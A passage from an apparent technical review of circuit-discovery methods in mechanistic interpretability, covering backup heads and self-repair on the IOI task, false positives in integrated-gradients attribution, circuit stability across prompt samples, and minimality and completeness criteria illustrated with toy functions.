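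If x is set to 0 while u remains 1, the backup b becomes 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the metric is still 1. Removing b alone doesn't change the metric either, but removing both lowers it to 0. The main component, x, is therefore disputed, and IG correctly identifies it as producing the answer. But neither IG nor single ablation reveals that b could replace x.

Gong and colleagues prove a related limit. In the intact model, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, in which case no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. Their proof does not directly cover IG, which also uses gradients from blended prompts, but the example shows that IG can fail in the same way.

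The IOI backups contribute 0.57 to the intact model's margin, so EAP-IG could give them some credit. Yet in Gong and colleagues' test, it ranked a random backup above a random other head only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The other heads included important parts of the IOI circuit, so the backups' scores weren't necessarily close to 0.

Whether a head is a backup also depends on the prompts. According to Rushing and Nanda, the IOI backups copy names in some other texts even when nothing has been removed. The backups also start copying names on the IOI task if they are given the activations that the name-movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can copy names, and that later heads do less of it when an earlier one has already done it. They point out that this can't be true of every task, because some other kinds of heads don't seem to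 have backups.

### Replacement or the release of an opposing effect?

A component can also appear to compensate for a removed one without taking over its work. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If the early component is removed, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Because the early component directly contributed x, the other 0.7x seems to have been repaired.

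*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair in general works this way. On this account, the later components already oppose the earlier one in the intact model, and ablation merely removes that opposition.

They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. If a is the core's activation on one statement and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two, they set the core to

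```
core activation = m + λ × (a − m)
```

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At 0, the core no longer indicates whether the statement is true, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron, or another direction in the model's activations, contributed to the right verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line, which they call an affine law:

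```
E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ
```

Here own_r is the contribution of direction r when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ_r is the effect of the core's signal on that contribution. A direction with positive γ_r is a relay, which contributes less as the signal weakens, and one with negative γ_r is a counterweight, which contributes more. Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a γ_r reliably different from 0, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

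For example, the line fitted to one neuron in Gemma-2-9B estimates its contribution on true statements as −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 when λ is 0. If an ablation set the core to this neutral value, the neuron would seem to repair 0.73 of the lost margin, even though it pushed against the correct verdict both before and after the ablation.

These results are good evidence that many compensating components respond gradually, and that the response is already present in the intact model. They are weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because lines fitted to three doses predicted the doses in between fairly well, but a curve predicted them better. The numbers of counterweights and relays may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues only examined directions whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsehood.

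A later component that cancels a fixed fraction of an earlier component's output cannot make IG and ablation disagree about the earlier one. In the example of x and −0.7x, the gradient already includes the subtraction, so both methods give the early component an effect of 0.3x if they use the same baseline. Only its direct contribution, x, is larger. The dormant backup in the earlier example can make the two methods disagree because it responds only to a large loss, which never occurs along IG's path.

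#### Are the IOI backups counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task by varying two of the three name-movers. Of the ten heads in the circuit that came late enough to respond, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Five of the seven were backup name-movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour is the release of an effect that was already active.

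But a head with a negative slope can still help the model reach the right answer. If own_r is 0.3 and γ_r is −0.1, the head contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 when the name-movers carry no information. It helps in both cases, but more without the name-movers, as we would expect of a partly active backup.

The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured fit this description, because the backups' total was positive from the start and then nearly tripled. The two studies used different interventions and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the backups probably did more than stop opposing the answer.

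Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both effects in the same model. They removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and divided up the difference between the heads' direct contribution and the margin that the model actually lost:

```
margin lost = contribution removed − release − backup response − normalisation
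```

Release is the change in a group of suppressing heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 came from the backup response and 0.32 from release, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Both accounts are therefore partly right. The backup response may itself include some release, because it counts any MLP layers that lower the right name's logit less than before.

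The balance depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues removed similar amounts of direct contribution from Pythia models of different sizes. They then repeated the ablations while holding either the main backup heads, or both the backup and suppressing heads, at their original outputs. A negative loss means the margin rose.

| Model | Contribution removed | Margin lost | Margin lost, backups held | Margin lost, backups and suppressors held |
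|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In Pythia-410M, removing heads that contributed 0.80 slightly improved the model's performance. Holding only the backup heads fixed changed the result by just 0.15, so most of the repair depended on the suppressing heads. In Pythia-12B, removing heads reduced performance by about two thirds of their contribution. On this task, ablation therefore understates the heads' contribution less in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in another model family, but they studied only IOI prompts.

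#### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Components also oppose each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to a model's activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions, and −1 for opposite directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

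When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened or weakened one layer's output, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion, which resembles Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights. When Patrawala's team removed the output completely, some layers instead added something in the direction of what was missing, which looks more like replacement.

The pattern does not explain the IOI backups, because Patrawala and colleagues found no sign of it in GPT-2. Their measure also covers everything a layer adds, most of which may have nothing to do with a particular task. But the pattern does suggest that in many newer models a component's large direct contribution can be a poor guide to its final effect, because the next layer may reverse part of that contribution.

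### Is the compensating head important?

The answer depends on whether the head is a backup or a counterweight. The table gives the task metric for the dormant backup b and for a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 from a main contribution of 1.

| Components removed | Metric with a backup | Metric with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 |
| Main component | 1 | 0 |
| Compensating component | 1 | 1 |
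| Both | 0 | 0 |

The backup is unimportant in the intact model, but the task depends on it once the main component is gone. It therefore matters to anyone who plans to prune the network or wants to know everything that could produce the answer. The counterweight is important in the intact model because it lowers the metric. Removing it has no further effect once the main component is gone. It is not a backup, because it cannot do the task itself.

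The main component's importance also differs between the two cases. With a backup, ablation suggests that the main component does nothing, although it produces the whole answer. With a counterweight, ablation correctly gives the main component's net effect as 0.3. If the counterweight subtracted the full contribution, the net effect would be 0, and the main component really would have no influence on the answer.

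Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant or important when it makes a large direct contribution to the output but the rest of the model fully compensates for its removal. By this reasoning, the component is important if another component takes over its work when it is removed, but irrelevant to the final answer if a later component always cancels its contribution.

McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that compensate after an ablation. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causes could help. Under his modified definition, the main component is a cause and the dormant backup is not, provided the causal model represents which component supplied the answer. The IOI backups are a mixed case because they already supply part of the margin in the intact model, and so help cause the answer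 there, but they supply much more of it when the name-movers are missing.

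## When is a high integrated-gradients score a false positive?

Ablation can miss a component that helps produce the answer, as it does with the name-mover heads. Integrated gradients (IG) can instead give a high score to a component that contributes nothing. Whether a high score is a false positive depends on what the researcher wants to know. A redundant component is a false positive for someone deciding what to delete, but not for someone who wants to know what produced the answer. A path artefact, whose high score comes only from intermediate points on IG's path, has no effect in any test that removes components completely.

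### Gradients from states the model never meets

EAP-IG with five steps takes only one of its five gradients from a real prompt. On the IOI task, the other four come from blends of "John" and "Sally" that never occur in training.

A large gradient at a single interpolation step can be enough for a high score. Suppose a head's output changes by 2 between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The gradient is 1 when the name is two fifths "John" and 0 at the other four steps, including the clean prompt. The average gradient is 1/5, so the head's score is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 in absolute value. That is more than the 0.28 that GPT-2 small lost when Gong and colleagues removed all three name-movers. You can't tell from the score alone which step produced it.

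EAP-IG's equal weighting of the gradients can also put components in the wrong order. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, construct an example with two components whose effects simply add up. The first component makes three fifths of its total change in the middle third of the path, where the metric doesn't respond to it:

```
first component:    change 5/3 × average gradient 2/3 = 10/9    (actual effect 2/3)
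second component:   change 3   × average gradient 1/3 = 1       (actual effect 1)
```

The first component gets the higher score, although patching the second does more damage. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.) Wu and colleagues correct this misranking with CEAP, which weights each gradient by the component's change during that step, as Neuron Integrated Gradients does. They prove that CEAP ranks components in the same order as patching when the components' effects are additive. But CEAP still uses gradients from blended prompts, so it would flag a path artefact such as x1 in x1·x2(1 − x2).

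These examples don't show how often false positives occur. On IOI, at least, EAP-IG's highest-ranked heads look reliable. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the ten heads it ranked highest in GPT-2 small all belong to the published 26-head circuit, whereas ten random heads would include about two. EAP-IG can be less accurate further down the ranking and when it scores edges instead of heads. In the *MIB* benchmark's model with a known IOI circuit, it ranked a random edge from outside the circuit above a random edge from inside it about 29 percent of the time.

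### What image classifiers revealed

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, where pixels far from the object can have high scores. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) divided the path for the classifier Inception-v3 into an early stretch, where the output was still changing, and a saturated stretch, where it hardly changed. The two stretches gave very different scores, and the full IG scores were more similar to the noisier scores from the saturated stretch than to those from the early stretch.

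This is consistent with attribution completeness, which requires only that the scores from any stretch of the path add up to the change in output over that stretch. Individual scores can be large even when their sum is small. If the output rises by 0.1, for example, one pixel can score 3 and another −2.9.

Miglani and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that mainly uses gradients from the early part of the path. It was more faithful to the model and less sensitive to noise, but its scores don't add up to the full change in output. Later methods had the same aim. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) focuses on the part of the path where the output changes fastest, and gives an example in which the gradients 2 percent of the way along were enough for an excellent explanation. *IG2* (2024) replaces both the baseline and the straight path.

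For circuits, leaving out the saturated stretch of the path would remove some noise without losing redundant components like those in min(1, x1 + x2), which get their scores before the metric saturates. But it would not reliably remove blocked components. In x1(1 − x2), the metric rises and then falls along the path, so there is no long flat stretch to leave out.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced spurious pixel scores to the straight path that IG follows. IG brightens all the pixels of a black image together, so the path passes through dim versions of the real image. Small changes that move a dim image off this path can sharply raise or lower the classifier's output, which makes the gradient steep in directions that have little to do with the change from black to the real image. These stray gradients tend to point in similar directions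 from one step to the next, so they accumulate along the path instead of canceling out.

Guided IG builds its path using the gradients at each step. Of the pixels that haven't reached their final values, it moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients toward those values, which helps the path avoid steep regions. Any such path preserves attribution completeness. Requiring the path to pass through fixed points on the straight line, called anchors, can also keep it from straying too far.

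Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method on closed paths, which start from an image, pass through two random points and return to the start. They argue that every pixel's correct score for such a trip is zero. Over 10,000 trips, the mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller with Guided IG than with IG, depending on the classifier. They also measured how well the scores matched objects that people had marked, and how quickly a classifier became confident when it saw only the highest-scoring regions:

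| Measure (higher is better) | Classifier | IG | Guided IG | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with marked objects | Inception, everyday photographs | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Match with marked areas | Inception, eye disease | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |
| Confidence from top regions | Inception, everyday photographs | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.546 |
| Confidence from top regions | ResNet, Open Images | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.701 |

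Agreement with marked objects is a doubtful test of false positives, because a classifier may use the background. The confidence measure is better in this respect, and Guided IG with anchors also improved on IG by that measure. Both methods used the same classifier and the same path endpoints, so some of IG's scores must have depended on the path alone. But without anchors, Guided IG did worse than IG in two of the four rows, so avoiding steep gradients can also discard useful information.

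### A score does not determine the effect of a change

Even from an exact score, we may not be able to tell how the model's output changes when a variable changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for any method with attribution completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of one variable each, a variable's score depends only on its own function. IG has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

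The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one variable moves within a distance δ of its actual value. For example, the user might want to know whether the output rises or falls as the variable increases. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The variable can take any value in an interval that extends beyond this range, and the baseline has some weight in the part of the interval outside the range. For IG's usual single baseline, this means that the baseline lies outside the range in question.
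2. The possible models include every function that behaves as hypothesised within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these assumptions, any rule that decides between two hypotheses from the scores alone satisfies

```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over all possible models. No rule can guarantee a better result than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 for each.

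Two functions of one variable illustrate the reason. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1:

```
f(x) = x                      f(0) = 0,  f(1) = 1,  rising at x = 1
h(x) = min(1.5x, 2 − x)       h(0) = 0,  h(1) = 1,  falling at x = 1
```

Attribution completeness makes both scores 1, because each function rises by 1 between the baseline and the actual value. But increasing x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers h to 0.9. Adding variables that act separately from x doesn't help, because linearity keeps x's score at 1 in both models. Completeness and linearity tie the score to the difference between the function's values at the two ends of the path, so the function can behave in almost any way near the actual value.

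The theorem does not directly cover ablation, which moves a component all the way to its replacement value. If that value is also the baseline, the range being tested includes the baseline, which violates the theorem's first assumption. In the example, both scores correctly predict that setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. When several components change together along the path, however, the same ambiguity arises even without the theorem. For example, x1 gets the same score in x1·x2 and min(1, x1 + x2), although ablating it affects the two outputs differently.

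The theorem also doesn't show how IG performs on trained models, which may be far from the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one input by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether each method could tell if increasing the input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. IG and SHAP did little better than guessing at either task. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

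Reliable methods exist for linear models and for infinitesimal changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the change of interest and running the model repeatedly with that change. For a circuit researcher who wants to know the effect of removing a component, this amounts to ablation.

#### What a nonzero score does prove

A defender of IG can reply that even a path artefact reflects a real dependence, because a nonzero exact score means that the metric depends on the component somewhere on the path. In x1·x2(1 − x2), for example, x1 affects the metric when x2 is 1/2, which would matter to a researcher who planned to steer the model by halving x2 instead of removing it.

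This reply is correct, so a score can be called false only in relation to a stated question. But it is a weak defence of a high score, because it applies equally to a score of 0.001. Almost every component of a transformer can affect the output slightly in some state. Researchers use IG to choose the components with the largest scores, and proving that some dependence exists does not show how large it is on real prompts.

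### Would another sample of prompts flag the same components?

A score also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG's circuits change from sample to sample. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, a task where the model must complete a date range with a later year. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and used each to search for a circuit. In other tests, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

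They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits are the same size and have an index of J, each contains a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the other's edges.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Edges that survive, if circuits are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 72 percent |
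| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 88 percent |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 percent |

When the prompts change, at least one in nine flagged edges, and in some cases more than one in four, are no longer flagged. Bootstrap resampling loses the most edges, probably because it repeats some prompts and omits others, which leaves fewer distinct prompts to average over. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and the average circuit in their study is well below that threshold.

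An edge that drops out isn't necessarily a false positive, because an edge's real effect also varies across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact ablation effects in GPT-2 small, a typical edge's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's scores often exceeded their mean, so the gradient approximation adds further variation.

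Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean. An edge that scores twice the cutoff would then rarely drop out, but one just above the cutoff often would. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that borderline edges may explain some of the instability, and that the circuits could have a stable core that their measure doesn't detect because it treats all edges equally.

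Changing the settings of EAP-IG can change most of the edges in the circuit it finds. On Greater-Than, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges, yet they matched the full model about equally well, each disagreeing with it on about 20 percent of prompts. The edges that only one version found may have been false positives, but it is also possible that each circuit was good enough for the task.

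Wu and colleagues repeated the resampling test on four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of the same three tasks, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, and used 200 steps to reduce numerical error. CEAP's circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. They were not consistently more faithful. So some of EAP-IG's instability seems to come from weighting gradients equally, not just from the prompts.

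They also found that the wording of a prompt can determine which edges matter. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. In one example, only 164 of the 712 edges in the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" were also in the circuit for "The teachers the parent". Using the first circuit on the second prompt made the model prefer the wrong verb form. So an edge that a search flags on mixed templates can be important for some sentences and irrelevant to others.

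Two differences may explain why Méloux and colleagues, in contrast, found high overlap for paraphrases. They didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

Repeating the search on new prompts can reveal which edges were flagged by chance in one sample, but path artefacts would recur because the model would respond to similar blends in much the same way each time.

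### Replacing gradients with relevance rules

Another way to avoid blended states is to stay at the actual prompt and replace the gradient with something less noisy. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the parts that produced it. Their score has the same form as EAP's:

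```
RelP score = (a′ − a) · ρ
```

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the original and the altered prompt, and ρ is a coefficient that replaces the gradient. To compute ρ, RelP treats some parts of the network as constants, including attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation. For smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, RelP treats that factor as a constant too. At an input of −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28 but its slope is almost exactly 0, so a gradient assigns the input almost no importance. RelP uses the factor, 0.22, instead of the slope.

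On 100 IOI prompts, RelP estimated the patching effects of some components much more accurately than a single gradient did. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with the gradient to 0.956 with RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. These figures do not compare RelP with IG. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made that comparison separately, using ten-step IG on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were similarly faithful to IG's when the components were sparse-autoencoder features, and more faithful when they were neurons. RelP needs one backward pass, while IG needed ten.

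In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for RelP in Llama 3.1 8B, where it did better than IG in almost every setting. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of subject–verb prompts per task and tested the circuits on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's performance, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

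RelP ranked the most useful neurons higher in these results, but this doesn't directly show that it flags fewer false positives. Although a better ranking pushes some neurons out of a circuit of fixed size, neither study tested whether those neurons were irrelevant or merely redundant.

The toy functions suggest that RelP could remove the path artefact, but also the high score that IG correctly gives a redundant component. At the actual state, RelP gives x1 a score of 0 in x1(1 − x2) and x1·x2(1 − x2), and in min(1, x1 + x2) if a ReLU computes the minimum. Single ablation gives x1 a score of 0 in all three.

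Treating attention weights as constants also leaves out a head's effect on where later heads attend. A head that helps only in this way gets no credit for it, even if the task fails without that head.

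## Does a minimal circuit have to include such components?

Whether a minimal circuit has to include the disputed components depends on what "minimal" means. A researcher who wants a small circuit has reason to leave out any component whose removal does no harm. But if two components are redundant with each other, a circuit that omits both fails, and a circuit that includes only one describes only part of the mechanism.

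### What "minimal" can mean

In the simplest sense, a minimal circuit has the fewest components of all the circuits that are faithful enough. Finding it is hard because n components can form 2ⁿ circuits. Researchers therefore often accept a circuit that would no longer be faithful enough if they removed any single component. Every smallest circuit has this property, but larger ones can have it too. Suppose the metric is max(x1, x2·x3) and all three components have the value 1. The circuit {x2, x3} needs both components, but x1 alone is enough.

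Wang and colleagues use a more permissive criterion. Write N for the whole network, F(C) for the average task metric when a researcher ablates everything outside circuit C, and C \ K for what remains of C after removing the components in K. Each component v in the circuit must have a high score for at least one set K of other members:

```
minimality score of v = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|
```

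If K is empty, the score is the effect of removing v alone from the circuit. Otherwise it is a conditional ablation effect, so v can stay if removing it matters once some other part of the circuit is gone.

A second criterion tests circuit completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, this score must be small:

```
incompleteness score for K = |F(C \ K) − F(N \ K)|
```

The circuit and the whole network must therefore respond alike when they lose the same components.

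The redundant pair min(1, x1 + x2) shows how these definitions differ. The metric is 1 with either component or both, and 0 with neither. The smallest faithful circuits are therefore {x1} and {x2}, but neither is complete. Removing x1 empties the circuit {x1} and reduces its metric to 0, while the full network still has x2 and keeps a metric of 1. Only {x1, x2} is both faithful and complete.

This larger circuit also meets the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues. With K = {x2}, x1 scores |0 − 1| = 1, and x2 gets the same score with K = {x1}. Single ablation corresponds to an empty K, which gives each component a score of |1 − 1| = 0, so both would be rejected.

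The criteria do not determine whether a circuit for x1(1 − x2) must include the blocked component, x1. The empty circuit reproduces the metric of 0 and counts as complete because it has no members to remove. But {x1, x2} also meets both criteria, since x1 matters once x2 is gone. A circuit that includes x2 must also include x1, because otherwise removing x2 would not change the circuit's metric as it does the full model's. The path artefact in x1·x2(1 − x2) never passes the minimality test, because no removal changes the metric.

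#### The criteria applied to a real circuit

Wang and colleagues used the minimality criterion to justify including the IOI backup heads, which have little effect while the name-movers are present. With the name-movers and several other backups already removed, removing one more backup lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.37 to 0.95. For two other backups, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1 percent of the full model's logit difference. One name-mover had a high minimality score because removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the formula ignores the sign of the change.

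The criterion has no threshold for a high score, and a researcher who tries many sets K is more likely to find one that meets a low threshold. A component that passes with a score of 1 percent has much weaker support than x1 in the example.

The 26-head circuit did less well on completeness. Its incompleteness scores were small for random sets K and for whole classes of heads, such as the name-movers. But a greedy search that built K one head at a time found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full logit difference.

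Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit that left out the backups, the heads that work against the answer, and three minor heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better. But removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, because the model could compensate with heads that the circuit lacked.

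### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges in a fixed order and permanently removes an edge if

```
D(N, C without the edge) − D(N, C) < τ
```

Here C is the circuit that remains at that point, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the network and the circuit, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses.

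With a redundant pair, the order of the tests therefore decides which component survives:

| Order of tests | First test | Second test | Final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | Metric stays at 1, so x1 goes | Metric would fall to 0, so x2 stays | {x2} |
| x2, then x1 | Metric stays at 1, so x2 goes | Metric would fall to 0, so x1 stays | {x1} |

Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer whose two attention heads feed the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals min(1, x + y). ACDC kept only the head it tested last. A method that ranks heads by a single gradient found neither head, but integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline would flag both.

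ACDC normally tests inputs from later layers first. If two interchangeable heads feed the same component, it should therefore keep the one in the earlier layer, only because of this order. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one experiment, where a two-layer model had to continue repeated text. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also describes the order as a setting that significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

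Searching over all the edges together does not necessarily solve the problem. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total EAP-IG score for a given number of edges. This circuit matched the model's behaviour more closely than one selected greedily from the same scores in three of six model-task combinations, and less closely in the other three.

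Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores differ too much from the edges' true importance, which can happen when components are redundant. In min(1, x1 + x2), for example, a circuit with one component is already perfectly faithful, but adding the second raises the total IG score from 1/2 to 1.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Conditional ablation can reveal redundant components, but testing every combination takes too much compute. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose testing each edge in two directions instead. Noising starts from the intact model and replaces one signal with its corrupted value. Denoising starts from the corrupted model and restores one signal to its clean value. They distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs, which they call gates. The table adds the blocked component for comparison.

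| Combination | Metric | Effect of removing x1 from the intact model | Effect of restoring x1 to the corrupted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x1·x2 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | x1 + x2 | −1 | +1 |
| Blocked component | x1(1 − x2) | 0 | +1 |

Chen and colleagues therefore label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The smallest faithful circuit must include every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to produce circuits like this, without the redundant parts.

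On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the labelled edges behaved much as the definitions predict. Each number in the next table is the effect of the receiving component on the model's output, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

| Label | Both edges kept | One edge kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0 |

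The gate types also matched the components' roles. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same function. For example, several heads that help detect the repeated "John" fed the same later head, which steers the name-movers away from that name. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

However, an OR label does not prove that a component is redundant. A blocked component gives the same two results (last row of the first table), although it cannot replace anything in the intact model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot identify every kind of gate.

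#### What the combination recovers

To test completeness, Chen and colleagues removed each circuit from the model and measured how well the rest still did the task. If the rest does well, the circuit must have left something out. They compared circuits of 1,000 edges from ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after the removal, so lower is better:

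| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Adding denoising to the search made the circuits more complete without making them larger. Denoising alone found circuits that were almost as complete but less faithful, because they missed AND edges. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising, and more faithful with EAP. They also varied less from run to run. With 1,000 edges removed, the model still answered correctly at least a quarter of the time, so none of these circuits contained everything in the model that could do the task.

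EAP gained the most, probably because its gradient at the clean prompt does not detect OR gates at all. The combined version adds the gradient at the corrupted prompt, and the sum is twice the two-gradient average that Hanna and colleagues tested as an alternative to EAP-IG that needs less compute. An edge that IG flags but noising does not may therefore belong to an OR gate, so a search for a complete circuit should not discard it.

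The removal test is only a partial check because it computes the incompleteness score for a single choice of K, the whole circuit. Chen and colleagues prefer it because scores from a random sample of sets K are unstable. With five sampled sets, ACDC's average score was 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6, while the removal test gave 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.13. But a circuit can pass the removal test by containing just one part of an AND gate. In x1·x2, removing x1 destroys the result, so {x1} passes even though it cannot do the task alone.

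### How many circuits can one network have?

A redundant pair allows two smallest circuits, one with each component, and the number grows quickly in larger networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

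They also tried to explain each circuit as a sequence of logic gates by matching each neuron's activations to the output of a gate. On average, 535.8 different explanations fitted each circuit. When they repeated the experiment with different networks, no network had only one explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling after about four gates.

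Not all of these circuits are real alternatives. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and the search counted both. By this count, min(1, x1 + x2) has three circuits, although only two are irreducible. But harmless edges do not fully explain why there are several circuits, since Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

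They call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This seems too strict for a redundant pair, because "x1 can produce the answer" and "x2 can produce the answer" are both true, and they conflict only if each is taken to describe the whole mechanism.

### Different mechanisms or interchangeable parts?

If two searches return different circuits, the network may be using different mechanisms for different inputs, or the searches may have picked different members of the same redundant groups. It is better to test whether each circuit also works on the inputs used to find the other, because comparing their lists of edges cannot show which explanation is right.

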